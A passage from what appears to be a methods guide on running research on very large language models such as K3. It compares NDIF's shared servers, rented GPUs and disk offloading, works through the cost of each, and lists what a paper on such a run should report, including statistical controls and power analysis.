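If a study still needs too many successive reads, the remaining option is a machine that holds the whole model in GPU memory.

NDIF's shared machines are free for researchers, and a single experiment on them can take a fraction of a second. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a researcher can develop an experiment on a small local model and run the same code remotely on a large one. The service is open to researchers and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

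NDIF's main limit is its choice of models. It lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models of various sizes, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B and an option to load other models on demand. K3 is probably too large, because it needs 1.56 TB of memory. A copy of the home page on another site, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists a single server with eight H200 GPUs, which have 1.13 TB in total. For a question about very large models in general, DeepSeek-R1 on NDIF is probably a better choice than K3 on a disk.

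The alternative for K3 itself is to rent GPUs. Eight GPUs with 288 GB each, such as Nvidia's B300, have 2.3 TB of memory in total, enough for the weights and a moderate batch. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more accelerators is for serving many users. Accelerate can place whole layers on different GPUs, so hooks written for the offloaded model should still work, although only one GPU computes at a time. Faster programs split each layer across the GPUs, but the hooks then receive only part of some activations.

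Whether to rent or buy depends on hours of use. At the spot prices of 12 February 2026, enough CPU memory to hold K3 cost at least $52,800. Suppose an eight-GPU server rents for $50 an hour, an assumed price that the reader should replace with a current quote:

break-even = $52,800 ÷ $50 per hour = 1,056 hours

At $100 an hour, the break-even point would be 528 hours. Renting therefore makes more sense for a group that needs less than several hundred hours, and the rented server is also much faster. If it wrote 200 answers at once, each at 20 tokens per second, it would finish 20,000-token answers in 17 minutes. Downloading K3 at 1 GB per second adds 26 minutes, and loading and testing might take another hour or two. The total would be around $150, for a job that takes 28 days when the weights are read from a fast disk.

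Offloading from a disk the group already owns is still cheaper for a few passes over fixed text and for data that must stay on site.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the model was the published one and whether the sample could support the claim. A paper on an offloaded run should give:

- the model's exact version, the hashes of the weight files, and any further compression or change in the number of experts
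- the software versions, number formats, processors and batch shapes, and whether each part of the model ran on the CPU or GPU
- the results of the comparison with a reference copy, including the normal rounding variation and how often the selected experts differed
- the measured bandwidth, the number of full weight reads and the total run time, so that others can estimate the cost of repeating the study
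- for transcripts from a host, the company, dates and sampling settings, and the result of the probability check
- the number of questions, topics and answers per question, how the researcher chose the questions, and which ones they dropped
- the token limit and the share of answers that reached it
- the planned sample size, the minimum detectable effect and the stopping rule, with the date on which the researcher fixed them
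- the number of hypotheses tested, including those screened out on a smaller model

Error bars should account for related data points, such as paraphrases of the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, and it resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm. Kaplan's earlier method (2026), which it adapts, also included changes known to have an effect. An offloaded study can run both controls during the same read of the weights.

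For comparisons between models, Kotawala recommends reporting the number of questions used divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, with a p-value of 0.049, but this ratio was about one half. A claim that an edit has no effect needs a different test, in which the researcher should state beforehand what range of effects is small enough to count as none, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it.
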